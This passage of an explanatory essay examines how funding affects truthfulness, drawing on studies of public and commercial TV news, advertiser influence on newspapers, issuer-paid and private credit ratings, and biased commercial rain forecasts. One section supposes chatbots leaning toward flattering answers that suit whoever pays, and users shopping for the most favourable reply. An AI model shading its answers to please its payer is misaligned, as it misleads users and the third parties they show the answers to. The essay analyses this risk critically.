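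Strömbäck found that daily viewers of *Rapport*, one of the two main news programmes on Sweden's public broadcaster, scored about half a point higher on six questions than people who never watched it. Daily viewers of the news on TV4, a commercial channel, scored up to a quarter of a point lower than people who never watched it. These figures adjust for education, political interest, earlier political knowledge and use of the other programmes. The average score was between 2 and 3.5, so the differences are modest but not trivial.

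*Aktuellt* had a smaller positive effect, statistically detectable in only one of the three periods. The gap between the two public programmes was about as large as the gap between *Aktuellt* and TV4's news. Funding can't explain why two programmes from the same broadcaster differ, so some of the contrast with TV4 may also come from differences in format or content largely unrelated to funding.

Norwegian evidence is less favourable to public television. According to Soroka and colleagues, Jenssen's *Does Public Broadcasting Make a Difference?* (2009) followed participants in Norway's election surveys and found no evidence that news from the public broadcaster NRK informed people better than commercial news. Soroka and colleagues' own survey, taken only once, showed a sizeable NRK advantage. The two studies differ in their questions and years, but the contrast suggests that some of NRK's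 apparent advantage may come from who watches it.

NRK may attract people who already know a lot. Science Norway described research comparing the political news of NRK, its commercial rival TV2 and two newspapers. NRK left the most references unexplained, and 18% of its stories required a lot of prior political knowledge. A viewer who didn't know which party a minister belonged to might have learned more from a simpler programme.

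The two channels' news may also have differed little. Jenssen (2012) notes in *Widening or Closing the Knowledge Gap?* that TV2 tried to compete where NRK was strongest, and that other researchers had found striking similarities between the two channels' news. The lack of an advantage for NRK is therefore hard to interpret. NRK's public funding may have made no difference to what Norwegians learned, or competition with NRK may have made TV2 more informative than it would otherwise have been.

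### Comparing whole countries

Comparing countries can capture any effect that public broadcasters have on their rivals. In *Media System, Public Knowledge and Democracy*, Curran, Iyengar and colleagues (2009) analysed news content and surveyed people in Denmark, Finland, Britain and the United States. Danish and Finnish television, where public service principles were strongest, carried more hard news than British and American television, and Danes and Finns knew more about public affairs. Roughly four in five of them knew that the Kyoto agreement was about climate change, compared with about three in five Britons and fewer than two in five Americans.

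But Denmark and the United States also differ in their schools, their size and how much they depend on events abroad. A small trading country has good reasons to follow foreign news regardless of how its television is funded.

People with little interest in politics provide a more useful comparison. *Does Public Media Enhance Citizen Knowledge?* (Aalberg, 2015) reviews research showing that very interested citizens were well informed in every country studied, including the United States. Uninterested Europeans still knew a fair amount, but many uninterested Americans knew very little. We would expect this pattern if television affected what people know, because people who don't look for news depend on what happens to be on. Aalberg also reports that commercial channels show more news at peak times in countries where public television is strong.

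*News Use, Political Knowledge, and Misperceptions in 18 Countries* (Van Aelst, Gehle and colleagues, 2026) is the newest large comparison and draws on a 2022 survey of 26,000 people. In most of the countries, people who often watched public television news knew more about politics than those who rarely did. Overall, frequent viewers of commercial television news knew less.

Van Aelst and colleagues estimate that, overall, the heaviest viewers of public news knew 64% more than people who never watched it, while the heaviest viewers of commercial news knew 39% less. The direction of these results is easier to trust than their size, because the figures can't be ordinary percentages. By the same measure, heavy viewers of commercial news in Austria knew 158% less than people who never watched it.

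Readers of upmarket newspapers, most of which are funded by sales and advertising, also knew more than non-readers, so commercial funding isn't always associated with lower knowledge.

This survey comes closer to measuring truthfulness than most because it also measured false beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change. Regular viewers of public news held fewer of these beliefs in 11 countries, and regular viewers of commercial news held more in seven, with the largest differences in Austria and Britain. In Poland, where the government had by then turned the public broadcaster into a propaganda outlet, heavy viewers of public news held more false beliefs and heavy viewers of commercial news held fewer.

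The survey took place only once, so Van Aelst and colleagues avoid firm claims about cause. They also asked about vaccines and climate change, and as they point out, false beliefs on these subjects are more common on the political right. If right-leaning viewers also avoid a public broadcaster because they distrust its politics, the broadcaster will appear to protect its audience from false beliefs more than it really does.

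### What viewers' knowledge can't tell us

The 18-country survey included a question on whether people knew that António Guterres was the head of the United Nations, which someone can learn even from a badly slanted programme. Knowing such facts shows that a person has picked up some news, but not that the news described the evidence fairly or made clear what was uncertain.

Studies of programme content have a similar limitation, because most of them count the subjects covered rather than check the coverage for accuracy. Aalberg cites research on seven German news programmes that found non-political content rose steadily on commercial channels between 1992 and 2007 but not on public ones. Another comparison, of 16 Western democracies, found more hard news on public channels even after allowing for how commercial each country's media were. More coverage of a subject such as the national budget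 gives viewers more chance to understand it, but that coverage could still mislead them.

Coverage has some bearing on truthfulness, because if a channel never mentions a pension reform, its viewers may assume their pensions are safe. A broadcaster may ignore the reform because few people would watch, or because a company that pays it would prefer silence. To tell these reasons apart, researchers have to look at cases where they know what viewers and the company each wanted.

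### Audience pressure and advertiser pressure

Audience pressure pushes an outlet towards what its readers or viewers want, and advertiser pressure towards what its advertisers want. The two often align, since advertisers usually want a large and contented audience, but they conflict when a story matters to the audience and embarrasses an advertiser.

Gentzkow and Shapiro measured audience pressure in *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010). They searched the 2005 record of the US Congress for phrases that one party used much more than the other. Republicans, for example, said "death tax" where Democrats said "estate tax". They then measured how closely the language of more than 400 daily newspapers matched each party's.

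Newspapers in Republican areas sounded more like Republicans. Within a single market, right-leaning papers sold relatively better in neighbourhoods that gave more of their political donations to Republicans, so a publisher could gain readers by matching their politics. Readers' preferences accounted for about 20% of the variation in slant between newspapers. The owner's identity explained far less, even though people often blame owners for slant.

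Newspapers might have shaped their readers' politics rather than catered to them. To account for this, Gentzkow and Shapiro used local church attendance, which predicts Republican support but which a newspaper's wording is unlikely to change, and still found a link between readers' politics and slant. Slanted wording is not necessarily false, so the study shows that income affects how newspapers frame the news, but not whether it also leads them to print more errors.

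In *Do Ads Influence Editors?*, Reuter and Zitzewitz (2006) tested whether advertisers influence financial journalism. They compared the mutual funds that five American publications recommended with the advertising that fund companies bought in those publications. The five were three personal finance magazines (*Money*, *Kiplinger's Personal Finance* and *SmartMoney*) and two newspapers (the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*).

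The magazines were more likely to recommend funds from companies that had advertised with them. This held after Reuter and Zitzewitz controlled for the funds' characteristics, the companies' total advertising and earlier mentions in the same publication. Those controls matter because a large, successful fund company might both advertise more and deserve more recommendations. The two newspapers showed no such pattern. They depended much less on fund advertising, so losing one fund company as an advertiser would have cost them relatively little.

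A favourable mention was associated with new investment worth roughly 7% to 15% of the fund's assets over the following year. But the recommended funds performed about as well as those the magazines would probably have chosen without the bias, so readers seem to have lost little money. The magazines' picks were therefore about as accurate as unbiased ones, but less truthful, because readers would have assumed that they reflected only the funds' merits.

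Car recalls separate the two pressures more clearly, because car owners want to know about faults and the manufacturer would prefer less publicity. *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (Beattie, Durante and colleagues, 2021) compared American newspapers' coverage of recalls with how regularly each manufacturer had advertised in them over the previous two years. Newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by their regular advertisers. The paper also found suggestive evidence that lower coverage led to more road deaths, though that is harder to establish than the bias.

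A broadcaster that carries no advertising doesn't risk losing a car manufacturer's business when it reports a recall. But these studies didn't include public broadcasters, so they don't show how much better one would have covered the same recalls.

Beattie and colleagues found less of this bias where newspapers faced more competition for readers, and more where they competed with online platforms for advertising. Competition for readers improves coverage of recalls because readers want to hear about faulty brakes, but it would probably do much less to reduce slant that readers prefer.

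## Credit ratings and the question of who pays the rater

A credit rating agency usually collects its fee from the borrower it is rating, whereas a newspaper gets only part of its income from a car manufacturer and writes about much besides cars.

Most agencies use letter grades to rate how likely a borrower is to repay, from AAA for the safest debt to D for debt in default. Plus and minus signs mark smaller steps called notches. Debt rated BBB− or better counts as investment grade, and many institutions can buy only a little lower-rated debt. Companies with higher ratings can usually borrow at lower interest, so a rating even one notch higher can save them money.

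A single bond's outcome rarely shows whether its rating was right, because safe borrowers sometimes default and risky ones usually don't. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026) cites historical figures from the agency Standard & Poor's (S&P), in which about 5 in 1,000 borrowers rated BBB defaulted within three years, compared with about 12 in 1,000 rated one notch lower. An investor with a few dozen bonds would probably never notice that an agency's ratings were one notch too generous.

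### How borrowers came to pay

Moody's and S&P, the two dominant agencies, switched from selling ratings to investors (investor-pays) to charging the borrowers that issue the bonds (issuer-pays). Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970, and S&P did the same for corporate bonds in 1974.

Economists offer several explanations for the change. Photocopiers made it easy for investors to share a rating manual instead of buying their own. In 1970, the Penn Central railroad collapsed with a large amount of short-term debt unpaid. This made investors warier and gave sound borrowers more reason to pay for proof that they were sound.

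Regulation had made ratings valuable to borrowers too. *Competition in lending and credit ratings* (Ahmed, 2014) traces US banking rules based on ratings back to 1931, and from 1936 regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the agencies considered speculative. But those rules were decades old by 1970, so they can't explain the timing on their own.

When borrowers pay for ratings, they can ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the one that offers the highest rating. Economists call this rating shopping, and it can inflate ratings even if every agency is truthful. Suppose each agency is equally likely to rate a bond correctly, one notch too low or one notch too high, and that their errors are independent. A single agency's rating will be right on average, but if a borrower asks three agencies and publishes only the highest rating, that rating has a 19 in 27 chance of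 being too high and will be two-thirds of a notch too high on average.

Investors who know that issuers shop for ratings can take it into account. Issuers of ordinary corporate bonds also have less room to shop because, as Ahmed notes, nearly all new issues carry ratings from both Moody's and S&P. Shopping is a bigger concern for complex pooled debt, where sellers have more choice about which agencies to hire.

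### What happened when S&P changed its payer

Comparing ratings before and after a change in who pays can't easily isolate the payer's effect, because the economy and the borrowers change too. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, solved much of this problem by using Moody's as a benchmark. They compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued from 1971 to 1978.

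From 1970 to 1974, borrowers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P, and S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P began charging borrowers in July 1974, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A recession or a change in the quality of borrowers should have affected both agencies' ratings, so neither easily explains why the gap closed. Because Moody's didn't change who paid it in 1974, its ratings are a reasonable guide to how S&P's would have moved if investors had kept paying.

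Ratings rose by about 20% of a category on average, equivalent to S&P raising one bond in five by a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this reduced the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved the average borrower in their sample $51,000 a year in 1974, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

The rise occurred only in bonds on which S&P faced a greater conflict of interest. These were bonds likely to bring in larger fees, and bonds of lower credit quality, whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. If S&P had relaxed its standards in 1974 for an unrelated reason, other bonds should have benefited too.

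Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. S&P may have been too strict when investors paid, since an investor is more likely to complain about a bond that defaults than about a good one that S&P underrated. The pattern of who benefited makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because S&P could have been too strict mainly with weaker borrowers.

Evidence from India is useful because it includes defaults. Since 2010, Indian regulators have required agencies to disclose how much of their income from each borrower comes from services other than ratings, such as consulting. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2015) compares the ratings that different agencies gave to the same borrower in the same year. An agency that also sold the borrower other services rated it 0.3 notches higher on average than the other agencies did, and the gap grew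 with the amount the borrower paid for those services.

An agency might have rated its advisory clients more generously because it had learned something good about them while advising them. If so, those clients should have defaulted no more often than other companies with the same rating, but Baghai and Becker found that they defaulted more often. The extra generosity was therefore probably a mistake that favoured paying clients.

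### When raters compete for borrowers

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, competition for readers can help keep newspapers truthful. But rating agencies compete for the borrowers they rate, so an agency may lose customers by being strict.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied Fitch's growth into a serious third competitor to Moody's and S&P. As Fitch's market share rose, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default. One explanation is that agencies protect their reputations to keep earning high profits, and competition weakens this incentive by reducing those profits. But Fitch didn't gain customers at random, and if it grew fastest in industries where ratings were becoming less reliable anyway, competition would look more harmful than it was.

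The stakes were larger in pooled debt. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans and bonds into collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs, and sold them in slices. The safest slice was paid first and lost money only after the others had absorbed their losses. Banks could charge more for AAA debt, so they wanted the AAA slice to be as large as possible.

In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) compared the size of the AAA slice in each of 916 CDOs with the size that a leading agency's own model supported. The agency often adjusted the result in the seller's favour, and it made larger adjustments when the model supported a smaller AAA slice. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades.

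The later downgrades suggest that the analysts' adjustments made the ratings less reliable, whereas good judgement should have made them more reliable. The adjustments also tended to bring deals closer to what sellers wanted, as one would expect if the agency was worried about losing their business. Still, analysts can have good reasons to overrule a model, and the study had no direct evidence of what they were thinking.

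### The case for letting borrowers pay

The accuracy of credit ratings today seems to depend on more than who pays for them. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared corporate bond ratings from three issuer-paid agencies with those of Egan-Jones, a small American agency that investors paid. They found that neither payment model produced stricter or more accurate ratings overall. Compared with Egan-Jones, S&P was stricter and more accurate, while Fitch was more lenient and had similar or lower accuracy.

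Egan-Jones did, however, update its ratings more often and make fewer downgrades of several notches at once, which is useful to an investor who wants early warning. It also reversed its decisions more often, and bond prices reacted less to its rating changes than to those of the issuer-paid agencies.

These results are compatible with the findings on S&P in 1974. Jiang and colleagues followed one agency as its payer changed, while Qin and Zhou compared agencies that also differ in size, staff and methods. A well-staffed agency with a conflict of interest can be more accurate than a smaller agency with a weaker conflict. Egan-Jones is also the only investor-paid agency in the comparison, so the effect of investor payment is hard to separate from the agency's other characteristics.

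Ahmed argues on theoretical grounds that issuer-pays is more efficient. In his model, companies know how likely their projects are to succeed, but bond investors don't. Banks can find out, but they charge more for loans. A company will buy a rating only if it expects the rating to be worth the fee. Weak companies therefore don't buy one, and investors can infer that a company that does is probably stronger. The fee also discourages some companies from borrowing for projects that aren't worth funding.

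When bank loans are cheap, the agency in this model can't let its ratings become worthless, because the best companies would borrow from banks instead. Ahmed tested this using a 1994 law that made it easier for US banks to expand across state lines, and the 1989 collapse of Drexel Burnham Lambert, which temporarily shut the market for risky bonds. After each event, ratings had more influence on bond interest rates for the affected companies, which suggests that investors found them more informative.

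But the model assumes that the agency values its reputation enough to be truthful in whatever it discloses. The agency can choose to find out less, but it can't inflate a rating to please a customer. The model therefore gives a good reason to charge borrowers if something else keeps the agency truthful, but it doesn't address the objection that payment might make the agency less truthful.

### When investors want a flattering rating

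Investors don't always want a strict rating either. An insurance company must hold capital, a financial cushion against losses, and US regulators require more of it for riskier bonds. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, gives the requirements that applied before a reform in 2021:

| Rating of the bond | Capital required per $100 invested |
|---|---|
| AAA to A− | $0.40 |
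| BBB+ to BBB− | $1.30 |
| BB+ to BB− | $4.60 |
| B+ to B− | $10.00 |
| CCC range | $23.00 |
| CC or lower | $30.00 |

An insurer with $100 million of BB+ bonds had to hold $4.6 million in capital against them, but only $1.3 million if the bonds were rated one notch higher. Riskier bonds pay more interest, so an insurer short of capital would ideally buy bonds that pay like risky ones but are rated as safe.

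Fazeli looked for this pattern in Egan-Jones's ratings from 2013 to 2015. Among bonds with similar characteristics, those paying the most interest were the most likely to get a better rating, especially near the investment-grade line. Moody's ratings showed no such pattern, although borrowers were paying Moody's. Egan-Jones may sometimes have had good reasons to consider a bond safer than the market did, but it is suspicious that it was most generous where its customers stood to gain most.

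Investors can also have a stake in particular companies. In *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest*, Tang, Peytcheva and Li asked graduate business students to rate companies using the output of a credit model. The students gave higher ratings when they knew that an important client would profit from a company's success, and lower ones when the client was betting against it. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated enough to scrutinise the rating. Students aren't professional analysts, but real rating agencies can face the same conflict. In 2013 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sanctioned Egan-Jones for falsely stating that it didn't know whether its clients held such positions.

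The newest evidence concerns private letter ratings, which an agency discloses only to its client. US life insurers' holdings of bonds with these ratings grew about tenfold after regulators proposed new capital rules in 2017, and reached $478 billion in 2025. Drexler and Polacek found that the insurers facing the largest increases in required capital bought more of these bonds than other insurers. If insurers used private ratings only to protect confidential information, as they say, both groups should have used them about equally.

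Default rates also suggest that private ratings were inflated. Investment-grade bonds with private ratings defaulted at a rate of 0.43% a year, compared with 0.09% for those with public ratings. After adjusting for other differences, Drexler and Polacek estimate that private ratings were about one notch too high overall and about three notches too high among safer bonds. They found no clear inflation among riskier bonds. Only 64 privately rated issues and 172 publicly rated ones defaulted, so the sizes of these differences are less certain than their direction.

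Buyers seem to have recognized that the private ratings were inflated. Privately rated bonds paid 1.26 percentage points more interest than comparable bonds with the same public rating, partly because they were riskier and partly because they were harder to sell. Once Drexler and Polacek accounted for the interest rate, knowing that a rating was private barely improved their predictions of default. The inflated ratings mainly reduced the capital that the regulator required insurers to hold, which leaves policyholders less protected if the bonds fail.

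A separate study by Li, Oh and Ricciardi of Columbia Business School reached a similar conclusion. The school's *Inflated ‘Private’ Ratings Are Masking Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026) describes private ratings as more inflated and less accurate than public ones. Institutional Investor reported the study's estimate that insurers may need up to $4.5 billion more capital each year. KBRA, which sells private ratings itself, argues that the study overstates both the scale of the problem and the effect on insurers' capital, according to Private Equity Wire's *KBRA raises concerns with Columbia study findings*.

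### What regulators have done

The SEC bars a credit rating agency from issuing a rating at the request of any client that supplied 10% or more of the agency's net revenue in the previous financial year. In late 2025 Egan-Jones asked for an exemption because an insurance company had ordered an unusually large number of ratings. The SEC (2026) refused in March, reasoning that such a client could exert substantial influence on the agency. It added that private ratings may increase this risk, because outsiders can't see them and point out problems. In a 2022 settlement, the SEC had found that Egan-Jones wilfully broke the same rule, a finding the company neither admitted nor denied.

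Egan-Jones had also applied to rate asset-backed and government debt, which the SEC had barred it from rating in 2013. In its *Order Instituting Administrative Proceedings* (2026), the SEC questioned whether the company had the money and management to produce ratings with integrity. Egan-Jones issued more than 3,200 private ratings in 2025 with about 25 analysts, according to Stenlund's *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen* (2026). That is roughly one rating per analyst every two working days. The SEC rejected the application in August 2026. Egan-Jones (2026) responded that it expected to address any concerns, and pointed to its early warnings about Enron and Lehman Brothers.

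Bloomberg's *Egan-Jones Probed by SEC Over Its Credit Ratings Practices* (2025) reported that SEC lawyers were also examining whether the company's executives had exerted improper commercial influence on its ratings. An investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing, and inflated private ratings aren't confined to one agency. Since January 2026, insurance regulators have been able to challenge any rating they consider an unreasonable assessment of the risk. They can compare it with other agencies' ratings and with the interest the bond pays, both of which buyers were already using.

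A more radical reform would have stopped sellers of pooled debt from choosing who rates it. In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a proposal by Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker to create a board, overseen by the SEC and made up mostly of investors. The board would have assigned an agency to provide the first rating for each new deal, and could have considered how accurate each agency had been. The bank selling the deal would still have paid for the rating, but an agency could no longer have won that work by being lenient.

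There were reasonable objections to assigning agencies. An agency with a guaranteed supply of work might have less reason to do it well, and investors might treat a rating from an assigned agency as officially approved. The bank could also have bought further ratings from agencies of its choice, so it could still have shopped for a favorable rating to some extent.

Congress dropped the board from the final Dodd-Frank Act and told the SEC to study the idea instead. The SEC published its study in December 2012 and held a public discussion in May 2013, but it didn't create the board. The United States therefore has no direct evidence of how well assignment would have worked for ratings. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, however, pollution auditors reported more truthfully under a similar approach.

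### When the payer is also the user

A personal chatbot subscription resembles the investor-pays model, because the subscriber both pays for the answer and reads it. S&P's ratings were stricter when the readers paid, which looks reassuring. But the insurers also paid for the ratings they read, and because they needed to show those ratings to a regulator, a generous rating was more useful to them than an accurate one.

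People use chatbots this way too. A manager might ask for an assessment of a plan in order to persuade the board, or a landlord might ask for a legal opinion to send to a tenant. These users may know that the answer is too favourable, just as bond buyers seem to have known about private ratings, but the people they show it to may not. Predicting which way such a provider will lean requires knowing what the payer intends to do with the answer.

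An insurer that receives a flattering rating of a bond can still see from the bond's interest rate that other investors are worried. Someone who privately asks a chatbot for reassurance about putting their savings into a restaurant has no such price to check, and may believe a flattering answer.

Business contracts can be closer to the issuer-pays model, as when a car manufacturer pays for the chatbot that answers its customers' questions about faults. Losing one such client matters less to an AI company with thousands of them than to one that depends on a few, and the SEC's 10% limit is based on the same reasoning.

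Shopping for a favourable answer is also much easier with chatbots than with rating agencies. A borrower has to approach another agency and may have to pay it, while a chatbot user can ask the same question three times in a minute and keep the answer they like best. As in the example of the three truthful agencies, that answer will tend to be too favourable even if the chatbot has no bias toward pleasing them.

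## Weather forecasts, where the truth arrives the next day

A bond buyer may wait years to find out whether a AAA rating was right, but anyone who reads a rain forecast knows by the next evening whether it rained. Government agencies and private companies forecast for the same places, so researchers can score both against the same rain gauges. In the mid-2000s, one of the most popular commercial forecasts was slanted, so quick and certain checking is not always enough to keep sellers truthful.

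### How to score a probability

One day can't show that a forecast of a 20% chance of rain was wrong, because the forecast allows for both rain and dry weather. Someone checking it has to collect many days with the same forecast and count how many were wet. The table does this for The Weather Channel, an American commercial forecaster. It comes from Bickel, Floehr and Kim's *TWC Southeast* (2011) and covers 365,282 forecasts for six southeastern states from November 2008 to October 2010.

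| Forecast chance of rain | How often it rained |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 30% | 32% |
| 40% | 52% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 60% | 48% |
| 70% | 86% |
| 80% | 90% |
| 90% | 93% |
| 100% | 95% |

A perfectly calibrated forecaster would have the same numbers in both columns. The Weather Channel's numbers nearly matched at 10%, 20% and 30%, but it rained more often after a 50% forecast than after a 60% one, partly because of a company policy described below.

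Good calibration isn't enough to make a forecast useful. Where it rains on 22% of days, a forecaster could announce a 22% chance of rain every morning and be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

The Brier score also rewards telling wet days from dry ones. It is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over many forecasts, with rain counting as 1 and no rain as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose rain falls on 5% of days of a certain kind. One forecaster honestly announces 5% on those days, and another shades the figure up to 20%. Their expected scores are:

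Honest 5%: 0.05 × (0.05 − 1)² + 0.95 × (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0475

Shaded 20%: 0.05 × (0.20 − 1)² + 0.95 × (0.20 − 0)² = 0.07

On the one rainy day in twenty, the shaded forecast scores better, 0.64 against about 0.90 (lower is better). It scores slightly worse on each of the other nineteen days, and those losses add up to more than the gain.

If the true chance is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is

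p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The first part depends only on the weather, so the forecaster can't change it. The second part is a penalty that disappears only when f equals p. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe.

Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. Without the squaring, a forecaster who believed the chance was 5% would expect a score of 0.095 for announcing 5% and a better score, 0.05, for announcing 0%, so the rule would reward false certainty. The public scoreboard in ForecastAdvisor's *Independent accuracy tracking* instead uses the percentage of correct rain and snow forecasts. A count like this would probably treat 5% and 20% alike, as forecasts of a dry day, so it would not detect the shading.

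Researchers often convert Brier scores into skill scores, which measure the percentage improvement over always forecasting the average frequency of rain. A negative score means users would have been better off with the average.

### The Weather Channel's extra rain

For *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (2008), Bickel and Kim copied The Weather Channel's forecasts from its website every day for 14 months, starting in November 2004. They compared 169,163 forecasts for 42 American locations, made zero to nine days ahead, with records from nearby weather stations.

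The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day 4,930 times, and it rained only 5.5% of the time. Meteorologists call this overstatement wet bias. It was worse in the warmer half of the year, when the average same-day forecast was 26.2% and it rained 17.6% of the time. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated.

Timing may explain a little of the gap. Bickel and Kim collected the forecasts in the late morning and counted only the rain that fell afterwards. Excluding earlier rain reduced the overall frequency of rain from about 21% to 18%, far too little to explain the gap between 20% and 5.5%.

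The bias lowered the company's scores only slightly. On these figures, replacing every same-day forecast of 20% with 5.5% would have raised its same-day skill score from about 36% to about 40%. A customer who compared forecasters by overall score could easily have missed the bias.

Bickel and Kim suggest a technical cause, unrelated to pleasing customers. The company's forecasters edited descriptions of the weather rather than the probabilities themselves. When they changed "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", for example, software adjusted the probabilities to fit. The software counted anything up to 29% as dry and seems to have treated all dry probabilities as nearly equivalent, so a 5% chance could have become 20% without anyone intending it.

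The forecasts for eight and nine days ahead are harder to defend. For eight days ahead, the company announced a 60% chance of rain 4,082 times and a 50% chance only 95 times, and its skill score was −12%. A truthful forecast that far ahead would have stayed close to the average, because the company's evidence didn't support anything bolder.

Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) explain in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* that the company deliberately issued few 50% forecasts because it believed users would take 50% to mean that the forecaster didn't know. A 50% forecast is informative, since it is more than twice the usual chance of rain. The company made its forecasts less accurate by avoiding 50%, and did so to appear more knowledgeable.

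### Government and commercial forecasts side by side

The 2011 study also included the National Weather Service and CustomWeather, a company that sells forecasts to other businesses. Bickel and colleagues collected 12.8 million forecasts for 734 stations over two years. The forecasts covered one to three days ahead for the Weather Service, up to nine for The Weather Channel and up to 14 for CustomWeather. The table gives skill scores for the three days that all three providers covered. Higher scores are better.

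| Season and days ahead | National Weather Service | The Weather Channel | CustomWeather |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–March, 1 day | 46.9% | 42.0% | 43.8% |
| October–March, 2 days | 40.9% | 36.9% | 40.5% |
| October–March, 3 days | 32.9% | 26.9% | 34.5% |
| April–September, 1 day | 35.8% | 33.0% | 31.2% |
| April–September, 2 days | 29.5% | 27.8% | 29.5% |
| April–September, 3 days | 22.3% | 19.9% | 25.5% |

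The Weather Service beat The Weather Channel in every row of the table. But in California and Nevada, The Weather Channel did better one and two days ahead in the cooler months, even though it had to forecast up to three hours further ahead there.

CustomWeather's forecasts were as accurate as the Weather Service's two days ahead in the warmer months, and more accurate three days ahead in both seasons. That comparison is less reliable because CustomWeather forecast rain over 24-hour periods and the Weather Service over 12-hour periods. Beyond six days, CustomWeather's forecasts were worse than the average too. When the researchers told its founder, he agreed that the method needed improvement.

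The Weather Service was biased in the opposite direction. Its three-day forecasts for the warmer months gave an average 15.8% chance of rain, but rain fell 21.9% of the time. Part of this gap may come from how it displayed forecasts. It never showed 0% and seldom showed 10%, and Bickel and colleagues counted a blank as 0%, as most readers probably would.

The Weather Channel's summer wet bias had almost disappeared by the second study. Its one-day forecasts for the warmer months overstated the chance of rain by an average of 6.4 percentage points in the first study and 0.6 points in the second. The second study left out same-day forecasts, which were 8.6 points too high in the first, so it can't show whether the 5.5% figure had also improved.

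### Local television in Kansas City

The worst figures come from a family project described in PRI's *Bad weather* (2008). J. D. Eggleston and his daughter Stefanie, who had a school assignment about the weather, recorded the 10 p.m. news on the local television networks for seven months at their home in northwest Missouri. They noted each station's predictions and those of the National Weather Service.

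The statistician Nate Silver used their results in his 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*, in a passage that a reader quoted at Econlib (2014). When a Kansas City meteorologist gave a 100% chance of rain, it stayed dry about a third of the time. Silver judged the stations' forecasts quite a bit worse than the Weather Service's, which the stations could have broadcast for free.

Bloggers criticised the project when it first appeared. plec's *Freakonomics and Statistical Illiteracy* (2008) objected that forecast errors mean little without another forecast to compare them with, such as one that assumes tomorrow will be like today. badmomgoodmom's *Frickin' Freakonomics* (2008) questioned the placement of the family's thermometer. Neither objection weakens the rain result much, since the Weather Service's forecasts provide a comparison and a badly placed thermometer doesn't affect whether it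 rained. A bigger worry is that a station forecasts for a whole metropolitan area, and rain could have fallen elsewhere in it but not where the Egglestons were.

One city's stations may not be typical either. *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media* (Brooks, Witt and Eilts, 1997) compared about a year of forecasts from the Weather Service and the main media outlets in Oklahoma City and found no clear "best" forecaster.

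### Why shading can pay even when everyone sees the result

Silver argues that people notice unforecast rain much more than false alarms, and that commercial forecasters overstate the chance of rain for this reason. If the true chance of rain is 5% on each of 100 days and the forecast says so, most people leave their umbrellas at home, and on about five of those days they get wet and blame the forecaster. If the forecast is 20% instead, more people carry umbrellas, and hardly anyone complains on the 95 or so dry days. Bruce Rose of The Weather Channel told Silver that if its forecasts had no bias towards rain, "we'd probably be in trouble."

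Users see every outcome, but few keep a tally, and even those who do would learn slowly. A user who wrote down twenty forecasts of a 20% chance of rain should expect about four wet days if the forecasts were honest, and usually one or none if the true chance was 5%. But honest forecasts would also be followed by so few wet days about 7% of the time, so the user would have grounds for suspicion and not much more. Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, in which frequent discovery keeps a source truthful, assumes that users draw the right conclusion from each outcome. Real users seem to draw almost no conclusion from a dry afternoon, though they draw a strong one when rain ruins a picnic.

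Television adds a more direct incentive. According to MPR News' *CNN: News managers pressure meteorologists to hype?* (2016), CNN meteorologist Chad Myers said local news directors often told forecasters to hype a storm so that viewers would tune in.

Public forecasters face complaints too. NPR's *BBC Weatherman Apologizes For Inaccurate Forecast* (2012) describes how a BBC forecaster apologised on air after storms interrupted a weekend that the BBC had expected to be dry. The computers had predicted rain, but the forecasters had been more optimistic. Because a licence fee funds the BBC, viewers who are angry about a wrong forecast can't punish the broadcaster by cancelling.

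### Were forecasters just being helpful?

A kinder explanation is that forecasters who exaggerate small chances of rain might be steering people towards the sensible choice, since getting soaked is usually worse than carrying an umbrella for nothing.

Suppose that for one person, carrying an umbrella is 1 unit of bother and getting soaked is 10. Carrying it makes sense when the chance of rain is above 10%. If the true chance is 5%, this person should leave it at home, and a forecast of 20% leads to the wrong decision. For someone in a suede jacket, getting soaked is 100 units of bother. That person should carry an umbrella whenever the chance is above 1%, so an honest forecast of 5% is enough reason to take one. Both people can weigh an honest forecast against how much they mind getting wet, but a forecaster who adjusts the number to suit one set of preferences takes that choice away from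 everyone else.

Shading the forecast upward could still help people who treat a 5% chance of rain as zero. But the known mistakes in reading rain forecasts are often different. University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) reports that many people thought a 20% chance meant rain over 20% of the area or for 20% of the time. Raising the number wouldn't correct either mistake. In the survey reported in *That's not what my app says*, a majority interpreted the probability correctly.

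The National Weather Service provides a partial test of whether overstating rain helps users, since it has a duty to be useful to much the same public that The Weather Channel serves. If overstating rain helped, the agency would also have had reason to do it, but its forecasts tended to understate rain. Wanting users to be prepared for rain also doesn't explain why a company would avoid forecasting a 50% chance. Rose's remark suggests that the company's own interests played a part, since the company would have been in trouble.

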